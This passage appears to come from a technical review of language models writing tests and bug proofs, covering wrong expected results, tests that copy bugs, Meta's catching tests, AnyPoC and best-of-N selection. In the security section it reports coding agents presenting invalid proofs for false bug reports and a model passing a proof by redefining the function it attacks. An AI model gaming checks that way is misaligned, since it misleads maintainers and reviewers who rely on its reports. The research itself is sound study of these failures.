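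| Reward | Output accuracy | Input attack rate | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result and breaking input, credited separately | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only correct tests that break the program | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| Mixture | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

Rewarding the tester directly for inputs that break the code led it to find many more of them, but it stated the correct output less often. The attack rate, which counts only tests with both a breaking input and the correct output, barely changed.

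Dividing the attack rate by the input attack rate gives the share of breaking inputs that came with the right answer. That share was 63% for the tester rewarded only for complete attacks and 48% for the tester with separate credit. The tester with separate credit found about a third more breaking inputs, but it lost nearly all of that gain by giving wrong answers more often. Its accuracy fell even further on inputs that broke nothing, from 72% to 39%, which suggests that it chose harder inputs in general.

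The tester rewarded for complete attacks also found it harder to give correct outputs for inputs that broke the program. It gave the correct output for 63% of them, compared with 72% of the inputs that broke nothing. A milder version of this trade-off appeared when Li, Dai and colleagues searched longer for training programs that could survive the tester's current tests. The input attack rate rose from 48.0% to 49.9%, and output accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.7%.

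This may be mostly a problem for weaker models. In VIBEPASS, the models gave the right answer for about 96% of the inputs that broke the program, compared with 90% of allowed inputs overall. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on every breaking input it found, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right on 82%. A model that finds an input by understanding the bug has already worked out much of what the program should have done. Models also find more breaking inputs on the problems they understand best, so these percentages don't prove that corner cases have become easy.

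### Tests that copy the bug

The errors described so far mostly cause false alarms. A tester that reads a faulty program can also miss the bug, because it may take what the program does as what it should do and write a test that passes.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) studies how often this happens. A regression test checks that later changes don't break behaviour that already works. The researchers took 145 real changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries, and planted small faults in the changed code. They kept a fault only if the library's own tests missed it and a model could write some test that caught it. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code and the faulty new code, and had it write a test for the change. It had up to six rounds to produce a test that passed.

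Afterwards the researchers ran every test on both the faulty code and the correct code.

| Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Only the tests in the first row caught the fault. Those in the second row required the faulty behavior, and they were at least three times as common in each library. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error, so it would fail once somebody fixed the bug.

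That failure would be a confusing false alarm, because the developer would have just corrected the code. Charoosaei and colleagues followed these tests through the later history of each library, and 83% to 91% still protected their fault at the end.

The model's reading of the code is one cause. Another is that tools that write regression tests usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they discard any test that reveals a bug. The tests in the first row were available only because the researchers also kept some that still failed after six rounds. The researchers suggest that tools should report such tests as possible bugs. But in their table, only 11% to 14% of the tests that failed on the faulty code passed on the correct code. The rest were wrong, so most of these reports would be false alarms.

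The study used planted faults and one fairly small model, which was instructed to write passing tests. An attacker that is told the program is faulty has less reason to treat its behavior as correct.

#### The fall from 25% to 14%

Tests written from faulty code catch about 14% of faults, down from 25%, according to *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), which Charoosaei and colleagues cite. The study used short programming tasks, not whole libraries.

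The researchers had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each task. They kept only programs that ran but gave wrong answers, and dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests. From the remaining programs for each task, they chose the one that failed the fewest reference tests. The model then wrote tests either in the same conversation in which it had written the faulty program or in a new one with only the task description. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. The models caught about 25% of the faults in new conversations and about 14% in continued ones.

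In a related experiment, every conversation was new, but some included the faulty program. Adding the program to the description lowered detection by about 13 percentage points on average. Then removing the description lowered detection by only another 1.9 points. Asking the model to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check its own tests didn't bring detection back to the level reached with the description alone.

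The tests written from the description caught the fault more often than the others, even though they were no more numerous, ran no more of the code, and in many cases reached the fault less frequently. This suggests that their expected results were more accurate. Prompt Coverage Adequacy, discussed in section 2, found the same pattern when it showed a model the lines that the model's tests had missed.

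Showing a model the faulty code can also help, though. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) removed the assertions from tests that had exposed 36 real Java bugs and asked GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, an older coding model, to replace them. Given only the rest of the test, the models produced assertions that failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one 41% of the time. When the prompt also included the whole faulty class, the figure rose to 54%.

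Most of this gain came from a rise in the share of tests that compiled, from 49% to 76%. Among those, the share that correctly separated the two versions fell from about 83% to 70%. This fall doesn't prove that the models copied bugs, because the tests that compiled when the models couldn't see the class may have been the easier ones. But we would expect such a fall if seeing the code helped the models write Java and also misled them about what the Java should do.

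An attacker could get both benefits by splitting the work between two models. One could read the program to find a promising input, and the other, without access to the program, could work out the expected result from the specification. The two models might still misread the specification in the same way.

Some scoring methods can hide the fact that a generated test has copied a bug from the program. In one experiment, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) counts an assertion as correct if it passes on the program under test. This is reasonable when the program is known to be correct, but if the program has a bug, the same rule would count an assertion that expects the buggy behavior as correct.

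### Correcting the expected result

Since so many errors are in the expected result, an obvious remedy is to keep the attacker's input and get the expected result from another source. The possible sources differ in what they require and in which mistakes remain.

#### A reference solution

*CodeSpecBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write specifications as code, gets its expected results from a contest site's judging system. In one example, the judge rejects the input ("a", "b") as forbidden but accepts (10, 4) and returns 2.5 as its expected result.

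*ATGEN*'s figures imply that a reference would raise the share of usable tests from 30% to 63% for the tester that earned separate credit for breaking inputs. The 63% is that tester's input attack rate. For the tester trained on complete attacks, the share would rise only to 48%. A team with a reference would therefore do better with the first tester, which finds more breaking inputs despite its lower output accuracy.

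Besides being rare, reference programs may contain bugs, because people usually accept a program as correct once it has passed a set of tests, and those tests can miss bugs. Bansal and colleagues call their reference programs "silver" for this reason. The programmer's choices also determine how a reference handles ambiguous cases. When a problem has several equally good answers, the reference prints only one, so a checker is needed that can recognise any correct answer.

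Using the program under test as a reference is riskier, even just to filter inputs. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) runs each generated input on that program and treats any input that causes an unhandled crash as invalid. A model must then repair the input on the assumption that the program is correct. If the original input was in fact allowed, this discards a counterexample. The method gives up and declares the program wrong only after repeatedly failing to find an input that runs.

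#### Voting among several programs

Without a reference, taking the most common output of several programs works if each program is usually right and their mistakes are unrelated. For example, the leap-year problem has only two possible answers, so if each of three programs has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time.

Voting makes matters worse when most programs are likely to be wrong. If three programs each have a 40% chance of being right on an input, the majority is right 35% of the time. An attacker looks for this kind of input. If two of the three programs leave out the rule about centuries, the majority answer will be that 1900 is a leap year, and the one correct program will be counted as broken.

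AdverMCTS had this problem, as described in section 2. Replacing the vote with a model's judgement helped a lot, but about one test in five was still wrong.

#### A slow but simple program

Many bugs come from the shortcuts that make a program fast. In the triple-sum problem, a slow program could try every set of three numbers and keep the distinct triples that add up to zero. It has no markers to move, so it can't have a bug where a marker fails to skip equal neighbours. A model is more likely to write the slow program correctly, and any mistakes in it are less likely to match those in the fast one.

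As in stress testing, a simple program that tries every combination is too slow to help find bugs that need a large input. A list of 200,000 numbers contains about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ sets of three, and even at a billion sets per second, the program would need more than two weeks to check them. The person writing the program can also misread the specification. If they think "distinct triples" means triples of distinct numbers, trying every combination won't correct the mistake.

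#### Properties of the answer

A correct property may be too weak to detect a bug, as with the triple-sum checks in section 1. A property may also be false. For example, a tester might assume that the year four years after a leap year is always a leap year. This holds for 1996 and 2000, but 1896 was a leap year and 1900 was not, so the test would reject a correct program.

Models do write false properties, and a few tests may not be enough to reveal them. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) examines postconditions, statements about what must be true after a program has run. Claude 3.7 wrote many that were consistent with all the manually written tests. When the researchers added automatically generated tests, they found that 32 of these postconditions (9.6%) were wrong.

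When a property fails, somebody has to decide whether the bug is in the program or in the property. In one experiment in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), an AI agent made this decision. The researchers reviewed each candidate bug before reporting it, which protects against false alarms. They didn't review the failures that the agent discarded, so some of those may have been real bugs.

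#### Debate and execution in *Nexus*

Huang and colleagues built Nexus to improve expected results when there is no reference. It starts with a model's first guesses, which then go through three stages:

1. Four agents criticise the guesses. One compares them with the specification, another concentrates on edge cases, and another checks general properties, such as whether a sorted list contains the same items as the original. The last imagines a likely algorithm and works through it step by step. A further agent combines their conclusions.
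2. A model writes its own program for the task, and the system runs the proposed tests on it.
3. If a test fails, a model sees the error and revises the expected result, for up to five rounds.

With GPT-4.1-mini, the share of correct expected results rose from 80% to 94% on HumanEval, from 46% to 57% on LiveCodeBench, and from 55% to 81% on TestEval, a benchmark for test writers. On ULT, it rose only from 20% to 23%.

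The stages helped on different problems. On HumanEval, debate alone raised accuracy to 92%. On LiveCodeBench, debate did not improve accuracy, but running and revising the tests without debate raised it to 54%. Debate seems to be enough for a short function, but not for an algorithm with many steps.

Differences in how the agents approach the answer also matter. CANDOR, an earlier system, has several agents discuss the same specification in similar roles. It improved GPT-4.1-mini's results, but it cut the smaller Qwen-32B's accuracy on one collection of easy problems from 53% to 17%. Nexus raised the same model's accuracy to 74%.

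The weak point of Nexus is the program written in the second stage, which may be wrong. If that program leaves out the rule about centuries, the correct answer for 1900, "no", will fail and the system will prompt a model to revise it, while a wrong "yes" would pass. The revision prompt includes the specification, so the model could in principle keep the right answer, but the process stops early only when the test agrees with the program.

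On contest problems, where most of the improvement comes from this comparison, running the program and copying its output might work nearly as well. Neither of Huang and colleagues' two baselines, direct generation and CANDOR, uses this simpler method.

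## What running a test does to false alarms

Suppose a reviewer claims that a leap-year program crashes on 1900. If we run the program and it returns "no", the claim is false. Now suppose the reviewer claims that the program returns "no" for 1900 but should return "yes". Running it confirms that it returns "no", but can't show whether that answer is correct. To see that the reviewer is wrong, we need the calendar rules, under which 1900 wasn't a leap year.

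An agent that must produce a failing test can't report a crash that doesn't happen. It can still raise a false alarm if its test expects the wrong answer, because running the test shows only what the program does, not what it should do.

How much running a test helps depends on the kind of mistake the reviewer makes. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met their requirements, without letting them run anything, and sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 rejections of correct programs. About 61% of the reasons were alleged errors in the algorithm or at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step early. Running the program could refute many of these. Another 26% misread the requirement or added something to it, and a test based on the same misreading would also fail the correct program. The split is rough, because a model that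 expects the wrong output may call the algorithm faulty for that reason.

### The arithmetic of a failing test

Suppose a quarter of an attacker's tests are wrong, a wrong test always fails a correct program, and the errors are independent. A correct program then passes one test with probability 0.75 and all five tests with probability 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. So about 76% of correct programs would wrongly fail at least one of five tests.

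In practice, errors tend to fall on the same problems, as section 3 described. In the extreme case, all five tests for a problem are right or wrong together, and only 25% of correct programs fail. But each of those programs fails all five tests, which looks like much stronger evidence than a single failure.

To work out what a failure means, we also need to know how many programs are buggy and how tests behave on them. Take these assumptions, which are for illustration only:

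- 30% of the programs are buggy.
- On a buggy program, 37% of tests are valid and make it fail.
- A quarter of tests are wrong. They fail every correct program and 91% of buggy ones. (In the other 9% of cases, the buggy program happens to return the wrong answer that the test expects.)

With 1,000 programs and one test for each, the results are as follows.

| Result | Buggy programs | Correct programs |
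|---|---|---|
| Fails a valid test | 111 | 0 |
| Fails a wrong test | 68 | 175 |
| Passes | 121 | 525 |
| Total | 300 | 700 |

Of the 354 failures, 179 occur on buggy programs, so a failure raises the chance that a program is buggy from 30% to 51%. But only 111 failures, or 31%, come from a valid counterexample. In the other 68 failures on buggy programs, the test's expected answer is wrong, so a programmer who made the test pass would add a second bug.

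Writing more tests and rejecting any program that fails one of them increases the share of rejections that are false alarms. With five independent tests per program, 297 buggy programs and 534 correct ones would fail at least one test. Only 36% of the rejected programs would be buggy, hardly more than the 30% of all programs that are buggy. Ranking programs by how many tests they pass works better when some tests are wrong, as the next section explains.

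A trusted reference solution can show whether a failure comes from the test or the program, which running the suspect program alone cannot. If a team runs every test on the reference and discards those that the reference fails, the 243 failures caused by wrong tests disappear, and the 111 that remain are all real. The team can catch more bugs by keeping the inputs from the wrong tests and using the reference's outputs as the expected results. If those inputs expose bugs as often as the inputs from the valid tests do, another 37 buggy programs will fail, for a total of 148. All of this assumes that the reference is correct, that the inputs are allowed and that each has one right answer.

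### Meta's tests for proposed changes

A company changing its own software seldom has a reference solution for the new version, but it does have the old version. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses the old version to find useful tests. Language models write tests for changes that programmers have proposed but not yet added to the shared code, and the system looks for tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Meta calls these catching tests, to distinguish them from hardening tests, which pass at first and protect against later changes.

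A catching test of this kind shows that the change altered the program's behaviour. Programmers usually intend to alter something, so this isn't yet evidence of a bug. Becker and colleagues therefore call the failure a weak catch, and call it a strong catch only if the new behaviour is wrong.

A shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and a programmer deliberately lowers the limit to $40. A test that checks for a delivery charge on a $45 order passes on the old version and fails on the new one, but this is a false alarm. If the programmer also reverses the comparison by mistake, only orders below $40 get free delivery. A test that checks for free delivery on a $60 order then also passes on the old version and fails on the new one. This test has caught a bug, but its results are the same as those of the false alarm.

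Meta has two workflows that take the proposed change into account:

1. The "dodgy diff" workflow treats the change (a "diff", in Meta's vocabulary) as though it were a bug. A model writes a test that tells the new code from the old. In the shop example, the test on the $45 order would do.
2. The intent-aware workflow begins with the code and the change's title and summary. From these, a model infers what the programmer was trying to do and lists ways in which the attempt could go wrong. The system plants each of these bugs in a copy of the old code, making a mutant, and writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant. It then runs the test on the actual change. For the shop, one risk is that large orders lose free delivery, which leads to the test on the $60 order.

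Both workflows focus on changes that another model has flagged as risky. Becker and colleagues compared them with methods that use no information about the change, using 22,126 tests in all.

| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence, while writing hardening tests | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | – |
| Tests for the old version | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
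| Same, but must run new lines of code | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% | – |
| Tests for the old version that catch mutants | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Becker and colleagues say that the two change-aware workflows produce about four times as many weak catches as hardening tests, which is true when the hardening tests had to run new lines or catch mutants. Compared with plain tests for the old version, the dodgy-diff workflow did only slightly better, at 2.5% versus 2.0%. Inferring the programmer's intention made the larger difference. These are all weak catches, so a higher yield doesn't necessarily mean more bugs.

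#### Filtering the weak catches

In October and November 2025, Meta's engineers reviewed 600 weak catches by hand and noted what the false alarms had in common. Many had nothing to do with the purpose of the change and occurred because the test runner or a web server had broken down, or because the model had written a faulty mock (a stand-in for another part of the system). Other tests checked details that programmers are free to change, such as how many times one function calls another. Some failures came from functions that the programmer had deliberately left unfinished, with an error to mark them as such.

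The engineers turned these signs into rules for discarding catches. They also wrote rules for spotting promising catches, mostly by looking for effects the programmer probably didn't want. One example is a value that changes from true to false although nobody edited the expression that defines it. Another is any change in behaviour when the programmer meant only to reorganise the code.

Three language models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) also judged each weak catch, based on the test, the details of its failure, the change and the inferred intention. Discarding the catches with the lowest scores cut human review by about 70%.

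The models were right more than 98% of the time when they confidently called a catch a false alarm, but this figure means little because nearly all the catches were false alarms. If only 12 of the 600 had been real, a filter that rejected every catch would also have been right 98% of the time. Becker and colleagues make the same point in a footnote and emphasize the 70% saving. They believe the filter lost no real bugs, though this is hard to establish with so few in the sample.

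The rules and the models' two scores agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. Becker and colleagues think the rules and scores pick up different signs of a bug. Tests from the dodgy-diff workflow give this some support, because most scores were more favourable to changes that programmers accepted than to those they rejected or abandoned. For the intent-aware workflow, only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant.

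#### What the engineers said

From mid-September to the end of October, the researchers contacted engineers about 41 of the most promising catches. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused severe failures. Of the other four, two led programmers to add protective code and two led them to abandon the change.

About one report in five was right, even though people had already picked the best candidates. With only 41 reports, the long-run rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 34%.

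The engineers could tolerate the false alarms because they were quick to dismiss. Instead of reading a test, they read a short message describing how the behaviour had changed and said whether they expected it, while the code was still fresh in their minds. This took a few minutes at most. If each of the 33 false alarms took five minutes, all of them together took less than three hours, or about 20 minutes for every real bug. This leaves out the time the researchers spent choosing the 41.

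In general, if a report has probability p of being right, it is worth sending when

p × (value of catching the bug) > (1 − p) × (cost of dismissing a false alarm)

At Meta's rate of 8 in 41, catching a bug has to be worth just over four times the effort of dismissing a false alarm. It easily is when an engineer only has to decide whether a value should have changed from true to false. Deciding whether the order of some items in a large data structure matters might take far longer, so Meta's rules favor catches that are quick to dismiss. The same error rate would do more harm if every failing test blocked a change, or if a coding agent responded by trying to fix code that already worked.

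### Written criticism and tests on the same code

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison in which one model judges the same programs twice, first by writing criticism and then by writing tests, to see how many correct programs it rejects each way. That would be the obvious way to measure the benefit of running tests. The nearest studies also give the side with tests some access to the right answers.

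In the second part of their study, Jin and Chen used paired correct and buggy versions of over 700 programming tasks. When GPT-4o only had to answer yes or no, it rejected 26% of the correct programs in HumanEval. When it also had to explain each rejection and propose a repair, it rejected 73%. Asking for a fuller review evidently encouraged it to find something wrong.

The researchers then tried using the repairs to check the models' rejections. When a model rejected a program and proposed a repair, they ran the original and the repaired version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the repair either changed nothing or broke something, they overturned the rejection. The table gives the averages over the five models, in percent.

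| Collection | False alarms, written verdict | False alarms after running tests | Missed bugs, written verdict | Missed bugs after running tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8 | 16.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| MBPP | 69.0 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| QuixBugs | 51.0 | 24.0 | 14.5 | 16.5 |

False alarms fell by more than half in every collection, and missed bugs rose only a little. But the benchmark's own tests have correct expected results, so we can't tell how much of the improvement GPT-4o's tests would have produced alone. Some of the remaining false alarms may have come from GPT-4o's tests, since correct programs should pass the benchmark's. Most of the five models are also well behind current ones.

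Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, kept the reviewer and the code the same and changed only the evidence. The code was GPT-5.4's attempts to fix reported problems in real Python projects. One attempt was supposed to make Django, a web framework, reject any setting other than true or false. The new code checked whether the value was in (True, False). Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 was still accepted. Anyone who ran the code with 1 would see this, but would need the request to know that 1 should have been rejected.

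Six models reviewed 122 of these patches. In one condition, they read organised but unverified notes about the changes and what might be missing. In the other, they read the results of the project's official tests.

| Reviewer | Defects caught, notes | Correct patches rejected, notes | Defects caught, test results | Correct patches rejected, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
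| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

When reviewers had only the notes, those that caught the most defects also rejected the most correct patches. When they had the official test results, this pattern disappeared for every reviewer except Qwen 2.5 72B. However, Guo and colleagues had used the same tests to decide which patches were correct, so the reviewers effectively had the correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that these findings therefore show the most that testing could achieve.

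They also tried tests that a model wrote from the problem report and the patch. They kept a test only if it failed on the original code because the requested behaviour was missing, and then ran it on the patch. Patches that failed such a test were defective 82% of the time, but those that passed were correct only 30% of the time.

These figures are less impressive than they seem, because about 70% of the patches that changed any code were defective. If the patches with usable tests were typical, a failed test raised the chance of a defect only from about 70% to 82%, and a pass made almost no difference. The sample is also small, since the automatic checks decided only 36 of 121 cases, and about 15 of those were submissions with no code changes. The other 85 cases went to the smallest reviewer, and the whole system rejected 66% of the correct patches. A reliable test would have helped a great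 deal, but the system rarely produced one.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) studies simulators written by language models. Wrong answers accepted by a testing method called Vouch made up at most 0.2% of all the answers checked, compared with 1.1% to 3.5% for three model judges that accepted the same number of answers. These figures measure missed errors, and a method that misses few errors can still raise many false alarms.

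Running a test can also create a false alarm that a reader would avoid. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns reviewers' comments into tests. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to change a text field's type, while an automatic reviewer suggested raising the field's maximum length. A model compared the two comments and classed them as raising the same concern. But the test checked for the new type, so code that followed the automatic reviewer's suggestion failed. The paper counts this as a strength, because the test captures exactly what the human asked for. If either change would have solved the problem, though, the test was too strict.

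Models can filter out false alarms well on a narrow task just by reading the code. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examines alarms from tools that look for bugs without running the code. The best model-based filter was 93% to 94% accurate at telling real alarms from false ones, but it was not reliable enough to replace human review. Most of these alarms concerned memory errors, which follow clearer patterns than mistakes about what a program is meant to do.

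### Security reports with a working proof

Open-source maintainers have had to deal with many false security reports. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the data-transfer tool curl closed its bounty programme, which paid outsiders for finding flaws, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. GitHub revised its own programme in May 2026 to discourage false reports, and it now asks for proofs of concept, which are scripts or inputs that trigger the flaw (*Ulysses*, 2026).

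In his own project, Agarwal used teams of agents to search for flaws in widely used software and told some of them to disprove what the others had found. Ten reviewing agents all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. It would have let an attacker decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching how the software responded. A fresh agent then compiled OpenSSL and tried the attack, and the flaw wasn't there. The reviewers had been wrong about how the program behaved, which a test could settle. Agarwal afterwards made testing compulsory.

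Asking agents for proof of a bug works only if somebody checks the proof. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 96 true and 96 false bug reports about large programs such as Firefox and SQLite. Each agent had to write a proof of concept or say that it couldn't. The researchers compared two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with their own system, AnyPoC, which ran on the same models.

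| Agent | True reports: valid proof | True reports: invalid proof | True reports: no proof | False reports "proved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 51 | 2 | 92 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 6 | 28 | 14 |
| Codex | 47 | 40 | 9 | 82 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 | 4 |

The ordinary agents claimed to have proved 96% and 85% of the false reports. Their proofs could run without showing that the reported bug was real. Some were separate programs that imitated the software and never ran the real code, and others used invalid data or stopped with an unrelated error.

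AnyPoC divides the work among three agents. The first checks the report against the code and documentation. The second writes and runs a proof. The third reruns the proof in a clean environment, without seeing the second agent's reasoning, and considers whether a real user could trigger the bug in this way. Zhao and colleagues drew half of the false reports from those that AnyPoC had already rejected, which gave it an advantage. Of the other 48, which came from public bug trackers, the two versions still rejected 40 and 47.

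Most of the improvement on false reports came from reading the code and documentation, without running anything. The first agent, which did only this reading, made 72% of the rejections on average. One false report claimed that a program copied memory in a way that the Rust language leaves undefined. The agent found that a newer version of Rust's documentation permits this. Running the code could not have settled the question, because the answer depends on what the language guarantees.

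Zhao and colleagues used AnyPoC on about 2,700 reports and found 121 new bugs, of which developers have confirmed 108. In two further cases, the reports had working proofs, but the developers replied that the behaviour was intended and revised their documentation to say so.

AnyPoC, the stricter system, costs $5.02 per report, compared with $2.42 for Claude Code alone, but it saves human work. When the researchers ran Claude Code twice to make the costs similar, it produced valid proofs for 56 of the true reports, but someone would have had to examine 366 proofs to find them. AnyPoC produced 82 proofs, of which 62 were valid.

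A crash on allowed input is better evidence of a bug than most test failures. *SmartPoC* (2025) reports that experts agreed with about 98% of the flaws its checks confirmed at run time in smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. But it warns that a model can get a proof to pass by redefining the function it is supposed to attack. *PoC-Gym* (2026) describes the same problem in Java, where many attempted proofs looked valid when they ran but never reached the vulnerable code.

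Even a real crash may come from a different bug than the one in the report. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a security benchmark, a language model reads the crash evidence and judges whether an agent has triggered the intended flaw. The model recognised 451 of 464 real successes and wrongly credited four failures, while graders based on fixed rules made roughly ten times as many errors. The most accurate procedure was therefore to run the program and have a model interpret the result.

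### Faults that are hard to test

If an attacker may report only what it can demonstrate, real faults that are hard to demonstrate go unreported. In the AnyPoC results, the two versions failed to produce a valid proof for 34 and 35 of the 96 true reports, or more than a third. They did better on the reports from Zhao and colleagues' own search, where AnyPoC had helped to confirm the bugs. On the 48 true reports from public bug trackers, they produced 24 and 26 valid proofs, which suggests that a strict requirement for proof would suppress about half of the real bugs.

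Some faults depend on rare timing, special hardware or a complicated setup that an agent can't easily reproduce. People have trouble reproducing them too. *Ulysses* estimates that about half of a sample of published security advisories had no proof of exploitation. A team that judges its tools by the number of bugs they demonstrate will tend to prefer tools that look for easily demonstrated bugs.

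Other faults only seem impossible to test. AnyPoC found one in Firefox's JavaScript engine that caused no crash and no wrong answer. Negating the text "2147483648" always forced the engine back onto a slower method. The agent wrote a loop that did this 200,000 times and compared its running time with that of the same loop on "42". The first loop took 165 milliseconds and the second took 5, which was enough for the developers to identify the cause.

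A team can also keep a report without treating it as confirmed. The system in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) runs a proof where it can. Where it can't, it lists the conditions it couldn't check and words its conclusion cautiously. Agarwal likewise let candidates with strong arguments but no working test move forward, flagged as provisional. This keeps some real faults from being discarded but requires more human review. Reviewers who rely on written arguments can also accept false reports or reject real ones. Agarwal's reviewing agents unanimously rejected a finding in the colour-management library lcms2 that later turned out to be a real vulnerability.

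## Choosing among programs with imperfect tests

A wrong test does less damage when a system uses it to choose among several programs than when the system uses it to judge a single one. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N candidate programs for a problem, and the system keeps the one that passes the most tests. Choosing well can greatly increase the share of problems solved. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that an early OpenAI coding model solved 33.5% of the HumanEval problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 for each, at least one was correct on 77.4% of the problems.

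### Counting passes

Suppose a model writes three programs for the triple-sum problem from section 1. One is correct, one sometimes returns the same triple twice, and one returns only triples of three different numbers because the model misread "distinct triples". A tester writes four tests, two of which have the wrong expected output.

| Test input | Result stated in the test | Correct program | Program that repeats triples | Program that requires different numbers |
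|---|---|---|---|---|
| [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | (-2, 1, 1) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| [0, 0, 0, 0] | (0, 0, 0) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| [1, 2, 3] | (1, 2, 3), wrong | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| [-1, 0, 1, 2, -1, -4] | (-1, 0, 1), wrong | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Tests passed | | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All three programs fail the test on [1, 2, 3], so deleting it would leave the ranking unchanged. The wrong test on [-1, 0, 1, 2, -1, -4] does harm because a wrong program passes it and the correct one fails. The correct program still ranks first, but two more tests like that one would put that wrong program ahead, three passes to two. Rejecting every program that failed a test would have eliminated all three.

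### How many tests have to be correct

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when counting passes favours correct programs. They needed the answer for CURE, their system for training one model to write both programs and tests. Their argument compares a correct program with a wrong one and uses three probabilities:

- p_u is the chance that a test is correct.
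- p_01 is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The correct program then gains a point on its rival only when the test is correct and the rival fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). It loses a point only when the test is wrong and the rival passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. Otherwise both programs pass or both fail. So each test changes the correct program's lead, on average, by

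μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

If p_u(1 − p_01) is greater than (1 − p_u)p_00, then μ is positive, and the chance that the correct program scores higher approaches 100% as tests accumulate. If μ is negative, that chance approaches zero, so writing more tests makes the choice worse. When μ is positive and there are m tests, the chance is at least

1 − e^(−μ²m/8)

In one experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and measured a p_01 of 36.5% and a p_00 of 9.1%. The condition becomes 0.635 × p_u > 0.091 × (1 − p_u), which holds when p_u is above 0.125, so selection works in principle once about one test in eight is correct. The threshold is this low because a wrong test favors a wrong program only when both give the same wrong answer. A version of the model trained with a simpler reward had a p_01 of 42.2% and a p_00 of 14.7%, which would raise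 the threshold to about one test in five.

Just above the threshold, selection needs very many tests. The table uses the 36.5% and 9.1% figures. The third column is an exact calculation under the same assumptions, and the last column shows how many tests the bound requires to guarantee a 95% chance.

| Share of tests that are correct | μ | Chance that the correct program wins with 16 tests | Tests needed for a 95% guarantee |
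|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.49 | Over 99.9% | 100 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 97% | 324 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 58% | About 8,200 |

The bound is very cautious, and it covers only one wrong program, while a real selection has to rank a correct program above all the wrong ones. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper bound for that case. With w wrong programs, the chance of choosing a correct one is at least 1 − w × e^(−μ²m/2), where μ is now the average over the tests in use. If half the tests are correct and there are 15 wrong programs, 155 tests are enough for a 95% chance of choosing a correct program.

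On yes-or-no problems, a much larger share of the tests must be correct. A wrong program that guesses passes half of the correct tests and half of the wrong ones, so p_01 and p_00 are both 0.5, and more than half of the tests must be correct. The same holds for wrong programs that don't guess. Suppose a leap-year program is right on 90% of the years tested. It passes 90% of the correct tests and 10% of the wrong ones, because with only two possible answers, the program and the test must agree whenever both are wrong. The condition is then 0.1 × p_u > 0.1 × (1 − p_u), which again requires more than half of the tests to be correct.

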